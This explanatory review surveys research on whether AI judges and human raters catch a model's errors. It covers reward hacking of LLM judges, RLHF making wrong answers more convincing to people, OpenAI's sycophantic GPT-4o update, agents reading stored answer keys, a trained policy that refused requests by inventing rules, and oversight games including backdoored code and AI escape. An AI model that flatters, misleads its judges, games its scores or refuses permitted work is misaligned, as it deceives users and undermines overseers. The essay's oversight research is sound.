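The method depends on the judge being able to do the task. A judge that solves only 30% of the problems will reject about 70% of correct answers, because they don't match its own. The formula guarantees only that it accepts no more than 70% of the wrong ones. Zhou found signs of this limitation on the programming problems. Committing to a solution first cut the excess from 38 to 23 points for a judge with 8 billion parameters, but raised it from 59 to 64 points for one with 1.7 billion, whose own solutions were mostly wrong. The mathematics version also needs a final answer that a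 program can match, which an essay or a business plan doesn't have.

### Where the effect was small

Qwen3 4B normally gets far more than 20% of grade-school problems right. Zhou lowered its accuracy by switching off its reasoning and asking for a short, structured answer, which left many wrong answers that the judge could approve. The next table compares that set-up with others in which the policy was more accurate. TruthfulQA is a test of common misconceptions.

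| Policy and task | Accuracy before training | Largest possible excess | Excess after training | Wrong answers accepted after training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning off | 20.9% | 79.1 points | 73.5 points | 91% |
| Qwen3 8B, reasoning off | 32.0% | 68.0 points | 62.0 points | 93% |
| Qwen3 4B, reasoning on | 83.6% | 16.4 points | 8.6 points | 54% |
| Qwen3 4B, TruthfulQA | 89.3% | 10.7 points | −4.1 points | Not reported |

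With its reasoning on, the policy gained only 8.6 points of unearned approval, in a single run. The gain was small because the policy made fewer errors, not because the judge had become good at catching them, since it still accepted more than half. On TruthfulQA, unearned approval was negative, meaning the judge rejected more correct answers than it accepted wrong ones.

The headline result therefore comes from an artificial situation, and nobody needs a language model to mark sums that have an answer key. However, developers do train models on tasks the models often fail, because those tasks leave something to learn. The policy's accuracy on them may be low without anyone deliberately limiting it. Zhou's main experiment doesn't reproduce the case where a policy knows more than its judge. The judge could have solved almost all of the problems, so the training exploited errors it overlooked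 but was able to catch. A judge that is unable to check the work would have no correct answer to commit to.

### Which errors a policy learns

When a judge approves a wrong answer, the model being trained does not automatically learn to give convincing wrong answers elsewhere. In *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home*, Yue and Vance (2026) trained two small models in 814 runs to answer short factual questions or say "I don't know". The reward was 1 for an accepted answer, 0 for a rejected one and 0.5 for "I don't know".

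When a judge rewarded a wrong answer, the policy usually memorised it for that question alone. On the training questions, the judge used to train a policy accepted its wrong answers 34 percentage points more often than other judges did. On new questions the difference was 3 points, so about 9% of the effect carried over. The main harm from a lenient judge was that the policy never learned to answer "I don't know". After training with a lenient judge, one Llama model gave 18 wrong answers per 100 new questions, compared with 11 after training with the answer key.

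A judge's preference about form did carry over. In all eight runs that tested a reward for long answers, the policy also gave long answers to new questions. This matters for the argument from judges' errors because polish is a matter of form and can be added to an answer on any subject. Learning a judge's preferred form isn't always harmful, though. Training on one judge's verdicts led a policy to write full-sentence answers about twice as long as before, and on one set of questions it correctly answered a third of those it had previously gotten wrong.

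These results seem to conflict with Zhou's, where errors became more convincing on questions the policy had never seen. One difference is that Zhou's policies showed some working along with the final number, which gave them a style of explanation to improve. An answer of two or three words leaves little room for persuasion. Yue and Vance also applied a penalty that kept the trained models close to the originals. They did not test longer, open-ended answers, so it is unclear which result is more typical of the work developers most need judges for.

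Making a judge stricter can instead teach a model to withhold answers it knows. Yue and Vance raised the score that one judge required, so that it accepted only 35% of the untrained model's answers. It rejected 11 of the 12 correct answers about capitals of former states, such as the Ottoman Empire. On questions outside its training set, the Llama model then refused to name 98% of the former capitals it had known. When the researchers blocked the words "I don't know", it got 94% of the refused ones right, so it had not forgotten them. A policy can therefore learn from a judge's false rejections as well as its false acceptances, and a lower false-positive rate has a downside if it comes from rejecting nearly everything.

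A policy also has to produce an error before the judge can reward it. In *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026) multiplied how often a policy already gave each kind of flawed answer by how often the judge accepted it. In all 12 main runs where the policy came to exploit the judge, the flaw with the highest product took over first. Flaws took over only on hard problems, where the policy rarely earned a reward legitimately. The researchers had planted the flawed answers in the policy's earlier training because the original model almost never produced them, so the runs are weak evidence of how often exploitation arises without that step.

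Training against a judge can teach a model to ignore instructions without anyone intending it. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on the scores of a judge that reasoned before scoring. The Llama model learned to refuse whatever the user asked for, invent a rule that forbade the request, and add an assessment praising its own refusal. For example, it did not write the essay when asked for at least 350 words on habits that lead to success.

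With GPT-4.1 as the judge, this policy scored about 90% on the creative-writing part of Arena-Hard, a widely used benchmark that was not used in the training. That put it ahead of several leading models of 2025. Much of the score presumably came from text meant to persuade the judge, more than from polish in the ordinary sense. But an answer that didn't follow the instructions still won, as in LLMBar's pairs, and here training produced it without help from the researchers. Rewriting another judge's prompt to warn against the trick did not prevent the trick from working on that judge.

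But the same policy scored only 39% on the benchmark's harder prompts, and two other policies that Liu and colleagues trained did worse on the benchmark. A person who read a few of the answers would also have noticed at once that something was wrong, whereas the answers that matter most to the argument about oversight would fool that person too.

Scores can also be inflated without persuading a judge. In the systems that Wahi describes, some agents reached a pass rate of 100% by reading stored answer keys, although their real ability was 68%. Better judgment would not have lowered their scores, because the answers were correct. The remedy was to keep the answer keys out of the agents' reach.

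### Human judges and the effect of training

The best-known evidence that training can make errors more convincing to people comes from Wen and colleagues. They studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a policy against a reward model. They used policies with 7 billion parameters on reading comprehension and programming tasks.

For the reading task, the policy had to choose between two answers to a question about a story and argue for its choice. The researchers trained it once with a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on such arguments and once with a reward model fitted to general preferences between chatbot answers. For programming, they had too few human verdicts to fit a reward model. They had noticed that people tend to check a program with two or three simple tests, so they rewarded programs that passed the two easiest tests for each problem.

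People then judged the answers without knowing whether they came from before or after training. For the reading task, 35 experienced readers had three minutes per question and could consult the story. For the programming task, ten students had ten minutes per program and could run their own tests. The table shows how often they accepted wrong answers, counting only questions that the policy got wrong both before and after training.

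| Task | Reward in training | Wrong answers accepted before | Wrong answers accepted after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Reward model for this task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | General reward model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

After training, the share of answers that people approved rose by 6 to 14 percentage points, although accuracy barely improved. The readers used their full three minutes both times and the programmers spent slightly longer on the programs written after training, so they were not making less effort. Most evaluators made more mistakes than before, so a few gullible ones don't explain the result.

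The evaluators' comments suggest how the answers misled them. Both versions of the reading policy invented evidence, but the untrained one often cited something irrelevant or argued for one option and then chose the other. The trained one's arguments were consistent and contained believable quotations and statistics. The programs also became harder to read after training, with fewer functions and a more complicated structure, so evaluators relied more on their own tests. Some wrong programs passed every test an evaluator wrote.

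Wen and colleagues also trained policies directly on whether their answers were correct. Accuracy went up, and people's false-positive rate rose much less than it had with the flawed rewards. Zhou's control with the answer key gave a similar result. In both experiments, errors became more convincing mainly when training rewarded approval rather than correctness.

### The problem with the missing stories

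Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll wanted to build on this work and began by rerunning the reading experiment. They noticed that their trained policy chose the same option about 98% of the time, whatever the question. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, published in December 2025, they argue that two faults in the code had made the reading task almost impossible to learn.

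The code cut each story to about 480 tokens, from an average of about 5,000. GPT-4o judged that 86% to 88% of the shortened stories no longer held enough information to answer the questions. The reward model received the question, the two options and the policy's argument but no part of the story, so it could not check quotations or work out the right answer.

If the policy can't find out which option is correct, its accuracy (*a* in the pass-rate formula) stays near 50%, and it can win more approval only by making its arguments look better. Training would then make the policy more persuasive, even if it could have learned to answer correctly under normal conditions.

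Chandna and colleagues fixed the set-up for the general reward model by giving both the policy and the reward model the full text of the story. They also replaced Llama 2 with Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and had the policy reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original experiment it had stayed at about 50%.

They then put the two old faults back while keeping the newer model and their other changes. As expected, accuracy stayed close to chance, but it did not fall while the reward rose, the pattern they used to identify reward hacking. They write that the two faults entirely explain the reward hacking in the original experiment, but this run doesn't support so strong a claim. The choice of model or one of the smaller changes must also have made a difference.

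Chandna and colleagues' test for reward hacking also doesn't measure how convincing wrong answers are. In Zhou's runs, accuracy did not fall either, yet wrong answers became far more convincing. Checking whether the same thing happened in the repaired experiment would require showing people the 28% of answers that were still wrong and comparing them with wrong answers from before training. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human study, so this is unknown. They also did not rerun the other reading experiment or the programming one.

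The criticism applies less strongly to the programming result. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions, and its 384-token limit on programs may have encouraged the dense style that evaluators found hard to read. But the critics say they would be somewhat surprised if such faults explained most of the effect. The researchers also deliberately chose a weak reward, since a program can pass the two easiest tests without being correct.

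According to the critique, Wen and colleagues defended the missing information as part of the design, because real evaluators often lack the time to read a long text. This defense has some merit, but the original paper does not mention it and presents the experiment as ordinary training practice. A developer who discovered that the policy couldn't see most of the story would normally fix the fault before training.

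After the critique, the paper supports a narrower claim than its title makes, but still an important one. People did accept many more wrong answers after training, and the critique doesn't change those measurements. The experiment shows that this can happen when the reward can't distinguish right from wrong and the policy can't learn to be right. It is no longer good evidence that RLHF has this effect when both models have the information they need, and the repaired run suggests that a policy will often learn to be right if it can.

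The faulty set-up accidentally came close to one part of the feared situation, because its reward model was *unable* to check the answers, whereas Zhou's judge merely failed to. But in the feared situation the policy knows more than the judge, and here neither knew the answer. A better test would use the verdicts of a judge that couldn't read the whole story to train a policy that could. The policy might learn to be right, because true claims are easier to argue for consistently, or it might argue for whichever option sounded better. Experiments with debate address more directly whether skilled argument favours the truth.

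### A sycophantic update to ChatGPT

Chandna and colleagues accept that optimizing for people's approval creates an incentive to mislead them, and say this has already happened in deployed products trained on user feedback. The most prominent example is an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, which OpenAI released in April 2025 and withdrew within a week.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the company's own explanation of how an update made its model more sycophantic. OpenAI trained the model on several reward signals, including correctness, safety and whether users liked the answers. The update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in ChatGPT, along with other changes. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. Besides flattering users, the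 updated model also endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

In the usual tests, automated evaluations looked good and users in a small trial seemed to like the new version. Some of OpenAI's expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy. It released the model because the users' response was positive, a decision it later called wrong.

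OpenAI completed the release on Friday, 25 April. By Sunday it was clear that the model was not behaving as intended, and the company changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. An earlier statement, OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, says the company had focused too much on short-term feedback and describes the resulting answers as "overly supportive but disingenuous".

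This case shows approval diverging from quality in a product that, by OpenAI's count, 500 million people used each week. The same preference shaped both the training and the user trial, so the trial could not reveal the problem. A second measurement does little to check the first if both depend on whether people like the answer.

The OpenAI case is weaker evidence about whether training makes errors more convincing. OpenAI published no figures for accuracy or for how often users accepted false claims, and it changed several things at once, so nobody outside the company can tell how much the ratings contributed. OpenAI also didn't ask users to judge correctness, and someone who gives a thumbs-up to a comforting answer may know that it flatters them.

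The speed of the withdrawal can support either side of the argument. Flattery is visible in the text, and people noticed it within days, much as Paul Christiano expected overseers to catch clumsy early attempts. But a wrong program that passes every test its reader thinks to run would have taken longer to detect. OpenAI has since said it will test models for sycophancy before release and will hold back a release over concerns about the model's behavior, even when user trials look good.

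## Whether errors get harder to catch as models pull ahead of their judges

In Chenyu Zhou's main experiment, training made wrong answers more convincing even though the same model was both policy and judge. The argument from judges' errors also implies that oversight will get worse as policies become more capable relative to their judges. This prediction combines the claims that more capable models make errors that are harder to detect, and that how badly oversight fails depends on the capability gap between policy and judge, not on the judge's own skill.

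Suppose a developer replaces both a policy model and its judge with models that are better by the same amount. If only the gap in skill between them matters, the new judge should catch errors about as often as the old one did. If the judge's own skill matters most, it should catch them more often. But if better policies make errors that are harder for any judge to find, it may catch them less often.

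### Fifteen models judging one another

Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, had 15 models solve problems and judge one another's solutions. Fourteen were open-weight models with 2 to 72 billion parameters, and the other was GPT-4o. The problems came from 12 benchmarks and included 2,347 in mathematics, 1,196 that tested knowledge and 901 that tested reasoning in ordinary language. The judges had no answer key and wrote out their reasoning before giving a verdict.

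Judges caught far fewer errors as the models they judged got better. In mathematics, Qwen2.5 72B accepted 32% of the wrong answers from Llama 3.1 8B, a weaker model, but 83% of those from Qwen3 32B, a stronger one. Nearly every judge showed the same trend in all three subject areas. The share of correct answers that judges accepted was already mostly high and came close to 100% for the strongest models, so some judges accepted almost everything from those models.

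A strong policy's errors tend to be on hard problems, which could make them look more deceptive than they are, so the researchers compared false-positive rates only on problems that every policy had got wrong at least once in 64 attempts. But problems with a wrong answer in the key are likely to pass this filter. A strong policy that solves such a problem correctly counts as wrong, and a judge that accepts its solution counts as mistaken. The researchers rechecked whether answers matched the key, but that can't reveal an error in the key. Such problems may explain part of the fall from 68% to 17%, though they would have to be very common to explain most of it.

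The trend also held for a judge with 235 billion parameters and for two judges that reasoned at length, although the decline seems to have been less steep for those two. Telling the judge to solve the problem first did not remove the trend. Chenyu Zhou's results suggest a reason, since a judge given that instruction still accepted most wrong answers until it had to commit to an answer of its own.

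### Fewer visible mistakes

One of the problems shows what changes as policies improve. Paul and Jesse each pick one of the first six primes at random, and the task is to find the probability that their sum is even. The sum is even if both primes are odd (25 of the 36 combinations) or both are 2 (one combination), so the answer is 26/36, or 13/18.

On one probability problem, Llama 3.1 8B listed the cases correctly, then added the ones with an odd sum and concluded that the probability was 1. The judge, Qwen2.5 72B, rejected this answer as contradictory and worked out the correct one, 13/18. GPT-4o left out the case where both pick 2, and the rest of its solution followed from that mistake to give 25/36. The judge accepted this answer and repeated the mistake in its explanation.

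The judge overlooked GPT-4o's error even though it could clearly solve this problem. A contradiction in Llama's solution had given it a reason to look more closely, but GPT-4o's solution had no such contradiction. Zhou and colleagues used another model to check a larger sample of wrong answers for contradictions, basic arithmetic or factual errors, and missing final answers. The more capable the policy, the fewer of its wrong answers had these faults.

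*Justified or Just Convincing?* (Zhu, Truong and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern with newer models. It tested whether a model's explanation helps a judge tell if the model's answer is right. The measure gives equal weight to right and wrong answers, and to cases the judge gets right and wrong without the explanation, so a judge that accepts everything scores 50%. Across seven models, including Grok-4, the most accurate ones tended to have some of the least helpful explanations, mainly when their answers were wrong.

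Ordinary preference training had a similar effect on one small model, Tulu 3.1 8B. The researchers looked at wrong answers that a judge accepted when it saw no explanation. On grade-school problems, judges who read the explanation rejected 72% of these answers before preference training and 60% afterwards. However, this comparison uses whatever errors the model made at each stage, and as the model improved, the remaining errors may have come from harder problems. Zhou and colleagues took more care to rule this out.

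Explanations did not help people much either. In a small study, 19 students correctly judged answers to competition-style mathematics problems 83.6% of the time without an explanation and 80.9% with one.

### When style can't be the cause

Errors can become harder to catch without becoming more persuasive. A unit test compares a program's output on a chosen input with the expected output, so tone and layout make no difference. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, treated the original tests for a set of programming problems as the judge and a larger set of tests as the truth. The share of wrong programs that passed the original tests ranged from 1.5% for Vicuna 7B, an early chatbot, to 31% for GPT-4o. Ranking the 17 models by this false-positive rate gave almost the same order as ranking them by accuracy (a correlation of 0.97).

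The likely explanation is that a weak model's wrong program fails on ordinary inputs, while a strong model's fails only on unusual ones. The strong model's errors are harder to find partly because they are smaller. This supports the claim that stronger models' errors are harder to detect, but it doesn't depend on judges preferring polished answers.

With reward models, whether errors get harder to catch depends on how the developer sets the passing score. With a fixed passing score, 16 of 19 reward models accepted more wrong mathematics answers from Llama 3.1 70B than from the 8-billion-parameter version. Iyengar then adjusted the passing score for each Llama model so that 90% of its correct answers passed. With that change, only nine of the 19 accepted more of the larger model's wrong answers, about as many as expected by chance. The reward models had scored all of the larger model's answers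 higher, whether they were right or wrong.

Such a shift would do little harm in training methods that compare one policy's answers to the same question with each other, since it raises all their scores together. It would matter more to someone using a fixed passing score to decide which answers to trust. Correcting the shift requires a sample of the new policy's answers already known to be correct.

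### How many wrong answers get through

A stronger policy also makes fewer errors, so the total that get past the judge can fall even as each one becomes harder to catch. The table below uses the false-positive rates of 32% and 83% from Zhou and colleagues, made-up accuracies, and an assumed 95% acceptance rate for correct answers.

| Policy and tasks | Accuracy | Wrong answers in 1,000 | Wrong answers accepted | Share of accepted answers that are wrong |
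|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weaker policy | 50% | 500 | 160 | 25% |
| Stronger policy, same tasks | 90% | 100 | 83 | 9% |
| Stronger policy, harder tasks | 50% | 500 | 415 | 47% |

Someone who keeps using models for the same tasks is better off with the stronger policy. The false-positive rate rose by a factor of about 2.6, so the judge accepts fewer wrong answers if the error rate falls by a larger factor, which here means to below about 19%. But people tend to give better models harder work, and developers train them on tasks they still often fail. If the error rate stays the same, the number of accepted errors rises with the false-positive rate.

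The judge's verdicts also become less useful for training, even on the old tasks. The judge accepts correct answers 63 percentage points more often than wrong ones with the weaker policy, but only 12 points more often with the stronger one, so its approval is much less informative about whether an answer is right.

### When a stronger judge hardly helps

A better judge may help little when the answers come from strong policies. In Zhou and colleagues' study, GPT-4o had little advantage over the much smaller Qwen2.5 7B on such answers, even though models that were better at solving problems were also better at judging solutions when averaged over all problems. Keeping only the answers that either judge accepted raised accuracy by at most about 10 percentage points. On reasoning in ordinary language, both judges rejected fewer than half of the strongest policy's wrong answers, and Qwen2.5 7B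 rejected more of them than GPT-4o did.

The researchers conclude that using larger judges will not by itself overcome the difficulty. Their main experiment can't establish this for judges in general, because the same 15 models served as policies and judges, so the strongest policy never faced a judge that was ahead of it. A judge's problem-solving ability also mattered more on some problems than others:

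- On medium-difficulty problems, models that solved more of them were also better judges, and the correlation exceeded 0.9.
- On some hard mathematics problems, Qwen3 32B solved about 60% and Qwen2.5 72B about 40%, but they judged solutions about equally well.
- On the easiest problems, Qwen2.5 7B and Qwen3 32B both solved nearly everything, yet their judging accuracy differed by about 10 percentage points.

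As on JudgeBench's programming problems, how well a model solved problems did not reliably predict how well it judged answers. Developers who choose a judge by its problem-solving scores could easily miss this.

### Oversight as a contest between ratings

The claim that the gap decides whether oversight works has its most exact formulation in a model by Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*. They describe oversight as a game between a guard and an adversary that tries to get something past it. Each has an Elo rating, a measure of playing strength that originated in chess. If the guard's rating is *E*<sub>G</sub> and the adversary's is *E*<sub>A</sub>, the guard's chance of winning is

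*P* = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*E*<sub>A</sub> − *E*<sub>G</sub>)/400</sup>).

With equal ratings, each side wins half the time. A guard that is 400 points behind wins one game in 11, or about 9%.

The ratings in this formula measure skill at one particular game. The researchers predicted them from general ability, which they measured using ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. Voters there may also favour polish, and the researchers acknowledge that the ratings are an imperfect measure. They predict that the game-specific rating stays flat at first, because very weak models can't play and small improvements make no difference. It then rises in a straight line with general ability and finally levels off, as it would in noughts and crosses once both players always play perfectly.

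The researchers first checked this pattern on a simple counting game, then applied the model to four games closer to oversight. In Mafia, a group has to identify a hidden killer among its members. In Backdoor Code, the adversary tries to insert a hidden fault into programs that the guard inspects. In Wargames, a role-playing exercise, an AI tries to escape from a company while another model monitors it. In Debate, the judge is the guard and the two debaters are the adversaries.

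For an adversary with a general rating 400 points above the first guard's, the estimated chance of successful oversight was 13.5% in Mafia, 51.7% in Debate, 10.0% in Backdoor Code and 9.4% in Wargames. The Debate figure is close to chance, since a judge that guesses would be right half the time. These estimates allow for a chain of guards, in which a trusted model vets a slightly stronger one, which then vets the next. Every step has to succeed, so two steps with an 80% chance each give an overall chance of 64%. The models in the study had general ratings between 1103 and 1377, a range of only 274 points, so the 400-point figures are extrapolations from the fitted lines.

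### The gap is not everything, even in this model

The fitted lines had different slopes. In Mafia, both sides improved with general ability, but guards improved faster. In Debate and Wargames, guards improved while adversaries stayed at roughly the same level. Backdoor Code was the only one where greater general ability helped the adversary more than the guard.

These slopes determine what happens when both sides improve. Call the guard's slope *m*<sub>G</sub> and the adversary's *m*<sub>A</sub>. As long as both are on the rising part of their lines, the guard's game-specific rating, relative to the adversary's, changes by

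*m*<sub>G</sub> × (guard's general gain) − *m*<sub>A</sub> × (adversary's general gain).

The gap in general ability determines the outcome only if the two slopes are equal. If the adversary's line is flat, only the guard's general ability affects the outcome. The adversary's line was nearly flat in Debate and Wargames. The table below shows the guard's chance of winning after different gains from an even contest, using slopes of 1 and 0.5.

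| Guard's general gain | Adversary's general gain | Guard's line steeper | Adversary's line steeper |
|---|---|---|---|
| 200 points | 200 points | 64% | 36% |
| 100 points | 200 points | 50% | 30% |
| None | 200 points | 36% | 24% |

If the guard's line is twice as steep as the adversary's, the guard can keep up while improving half as fast. The guard falls behind when the adversary's line is steeper, even if both improve equally. The model's prediction therefore depends on the kind of task, so citing it as evidence that the gap alone determines the outcome is misleading.

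Backdoor Code also provides some evidence against the claim that stronger models' errors are harder to detect. More capable adversaries inserted working faults more often, but the guard was no more likely to miss a working fault from a more capable model than from a weaker one. The researchers say these faults were often obvious to people, so they may have been too easy to detect for a difference to show.

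In all four games, the adversaries were following instructions to win, and no one trained them against a guard.

### Training against judges of different skill

In *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, Wang (2026) directly compared the effect of the gap between model and judge with that of the judge's own skill. Wang trained two Qwen2.5 policies, with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters, on grade-school mathematics problems. Eight judges provided the reward, in 12 policy–judge pairings. Each judge saw a problem and a solution and judged whether the final answer was correct, without reasoning first.

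The measure of a judge's skill is its *AUC*, the chance that it gives a random correct answer a higher score than a random wrong one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. Wang measured this before training and, for each pairing, chose a passing score that accepted 80% of correct answers. If the false-positive rate was *f*<sub>0</sub> before training and *f* later, the *fooled fraction* is

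*h* = (*f* − *f*<sub>0</sub>) / (1 − *f*<sub>0</sub>).

It is 0 if the judge accepts no more wrong answers than before and 1 if the judge accepts every wrong answer. The next table covers the four judges that Wang paired with both policies.

| Judge | Policy size | AUC before training | Wrong answers accepted, before → after | Fooled fraction after 101–150 steps | Estimated steps until it reached 0.5 |
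|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.5B | 0.740 | 45% → 99% | 0.975 | 19 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1.5B | 0.677 | 56% → 98% | 0.965 | 21 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.5B | 0.762 | 45% → 91% | 0.834 | 39 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.5B | 0.697 | 54% → 91% | 0.802 | 46 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.5B | 0.844 | 27% → 86% | 0.816 | 26 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 1.5B | 0.808 | 36% → 78% | 0.654 | 37 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.5B | 0.885 | 16% → 47% | 0.374 | 192 |
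| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.5B | 0.873 | 22% → 54% | 0.414 | 90 |

Even the best of these judges ended up accepting about half of the wrong answers. It accepted one solution that correctly worked out that three children had drawn 5, 8 and 28 pictures, but then added them up to 31 instead of 41. The judge's approval rose in every pairing where Wang recorded it, but average accuracy on new problems didn't rise by more than 4 percentage points in any of the 12 pairings.

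More skilled judges were fooled less often. Across the 12 pairings, the correlation between the judge's AUC and the fooled fraction was −0.69. The correlation between the judge's lead over the policy and the fooled fraction was weaker, at −0.30, and its uncertainty range included zero.

Before running most of the experiments, Wang chose two comparisons in which the less skilled judge had the larger lead over its policy. The lead is the judge's AUC minus the policy's accuracy, after converting both to log-odds, a scale that stretches out differences near 0 and 1. In the first comparison, the Qwen judge with 3 billion parameters led the small policy by 2.40, while the one with 7 billion led the larger policy by 1.49. If the lead determined how quickly a judge was fooled, the 3-billion judge should have lasted at least as long as the other, but its fooled fraction reached 0.5 about 3.5 times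 sooner. In the second comparison, the leads were 1.76 and 0.99, and the judge with the larger lead was again fooled sooner, after about 19 steps compared with 37.

Another way to test the gap is to keep the judge the same and change the policy. Each judge had a smaller lead over the larger policy, so the larger policy should have fooled it more thoroughly. For three of the four judges in the table, the fooled fraction was a little lower with the larger policy. For Qwen2.5 7B it was slightly higher, but the difference disappeared when Wang corrected for answers that the marking program had misread. Wang cites a similar result from 2023, when Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that a policy with 6 billion parameters over-optimised its reward model about as much as one with 1.2 billion.

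### What small policies and a single dataset leave open

These results count against the idea that the gap alone determines the outcome, but they don't establish that the judge's skill alone does. The gap is calculated from the judge's AUC, so the two measures overlap, and Wang acknowledges that 12 pairings are too few to separate their effects formally. Each pairing had only two to four training runs, all on the same set of mathematics problems. The policies had at most 1.5 billion parameters, and the judges had at most 8 billion and gave their verdicts immediately.

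The judge was at least as large as the policy in all but one pairing. The exception was a Qwen3 judge with 0.6 billion parameters, which solved 58.5% of the problems, compared with 61% for the policy. Its fooled fraction reached 0.98, but the Qwen2.5 judge with 1.5 billion parameters had already reached 0.965 against the same policy, which left almost no room for a worse result. The higher figure therefore isn't clear evidence that errors get harder to catch when the policy is ahead of its judge. The Qwen3 judge and the policy were also too close in ability to properly test this.

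Kenton and colleagues trained a policy that was ahead of its judge and found that weakening the judge made reward hacking start sooner. But a weaker judge is both less skilled and further behind the policy, so either difference could explain the result.

Skill at telling right answers from wrong ones may also fail to protect other kinds of judge from exploitation. Wang cites work on mathematical judges in which more accurate ones were still exploitable, especially after further training. The correlation with AUC should therefore not reassure a developer who has just trained a judge to score better on a fixed test.

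### Blind spots that policy and judge share

A judge may also miss a particular policy's errors because it makes the same mistakes. The clearest case is a model judging its own answers, where judge and policy are equally able. *Verification Mirage* (2026) had six models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model wrote each answer. All six accepted their own wrong answers more readily than other models', even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how convincing each model's errors were in general. The odds of acceptance were 2.3 to 8.5 times as high. A judge that accepted half of the other models' wrong answers would therefore accept roughly 70% to 90% of its own.

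Choosing a judge from another company may help, but some wrong answers fool most judges. Iyengar examined 11,015 wrong answers to competition mathematics problems and found that, for a third of them, at least six of eight judges accepted the answer. Taking the majority of nine verdicts raised the share of wrong answers accepted from 50.7% to 53.4%. On graduate-level science questions, however, the same procedure cut that share by a quarter. Voting can backfire when most judges make the same mistake, though it helps when their mistakes differ.

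### If judges and policies improve at different speeds

Wang's results suggest that oversight should get better if judges and policies improve together, because more skilled judges resisted training for longer. Zhou and colleagues' findings are less encouraging. Problems that are now hard would become manageable for both models, which should make judges more reliable. But the policies' errors would also contain fewer contradictions and slips, so a judge that relies on those to catch errors would have to start checking the steps that look right. In the Elo model, whether oversight improves depends on whether the judge or the policy gains more from general ability in the task at hand.

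If policies improve faster than their judges, Zhou and colleagues' results predict that judges will catch a smaller share of errors, although the total number missed could still fall on familiar tasks. In the Elo model, a judge can improve more slowly than the policy and remain as effective against it only if ability helps judging more than it helps evasion. Wang found no consistent harm from making the policy larger while keeping the judge the same. This is weak grounds for optimism because the larger policy was only three times the size of the smaller one and was still no more capable than most of its judges.

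A judge's skill also depends partly on which model it is judging. Before any training against the judge, all four judges in Wang's table had a lower AUC on the larger policy's answers than on the smaller policy's. They also accepted more of the larger policy's wrong answers, although the passing score let through 80% of each policy's correct ones. This differs from Iyengar's result with reward models, where adjusting the passing score removed the effect. The larger policy's errors may have been harder to catch because they came from harder problems, but a developer would face that difficulty too.

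A judge's AUC on last year's policy may therefore overstate how well it judges this year's. Iyengar recommends measuring the judge again whenever the policy changes, on a sample of the new policy's answers with known labels. In mathematics and programming, answer keys and more thorough tests can supply those labels. When a policy is ahead of every available checker, nobody can label the sample reliably, so the developer cannot tell whether the judge's skill has fallen.

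## Whether skilled argument favours the truth

Skilled argument may help a right answer more than a wrong one, because a judge can check some of the evidence for a true claim and an opponent can show where a false one is wrong. In the prime-number problem, where the judge repeated GPT-4o's mistake, a critic could have pointed out the missing case in one sentence, and the judge could have confirmed it in seconds. If so, the argument from judges' errors is weaker, since it relies on the assumption that arguing well helps right and wrong answers about equally.

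Researchers use two set-ups to test the assumption that skilled argument favours the truth. In *consultancy*, one model argues to a judge for one answer, which may be right or wrong. *Debate* adds an opponent. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed debate in 2018 as a way to supervise stronger models. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (Rahman, Issaka and colleagues, 2025) describes the hope behind this method, that keeping a deceptive case consistent is harder than exposing its weak points.

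### What an opponent changes

In a toy model of this disagreement, a skilful argument moves the judge a distance *s* towards whichever answer it supports. An argument for the right answer moves the judge a further distance *e*, because the judge can check part of it.

| Set-up | Net push towards the right answer |
|---|---|
| Consultant argues for the right answer | *s* + *e* |
| Consultant argues for the wrong answer | −*s* |
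| Debate between equally skilled models | *e* |
| Debate in which the wrong side is more skilful by *d* | *e* − *d* |

As *s* grows, a judge who hears only a consultant ends up believing whatever the consultant says. If the consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time, the judge is right half the time. In a debate between equals, skill cancels out and only *e* is left. If better debaters also find better evidence, *e* grows with skill, and skilled argument favours the truth. If the judge can't check either side's claims, *e* is zero and debate doesn't help the judge find the right answer.

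An opponent should be most useful when the judge has overlooked an error, because pointing it out is enough. When the judge cannot check the answer, the opponent has to reduce the dispute to a smaller point that the judge can settle, which is not possible in every dispute.

### Early results depended on hidden information

In the first experiments, in 2022, Parrish and colleagues had people argue over questions from QuALITY, the reading test with long stories. The short debates did not make judges significantly more accurate. Debate worked better when the debaters could read a text that the judge could not see. In that setting, Michael and colleagues found in 2023 that debate beat consultancy with skilled human debaters, but not with GPT-4.

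*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) reported good results with language models. According to *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), debates between stronger models helped weaker judges, and optimising the debaters for persuasiveness improved the results further. This is the most direct evidence against the assumption that persuasive skill helps right and wrong answers equally.

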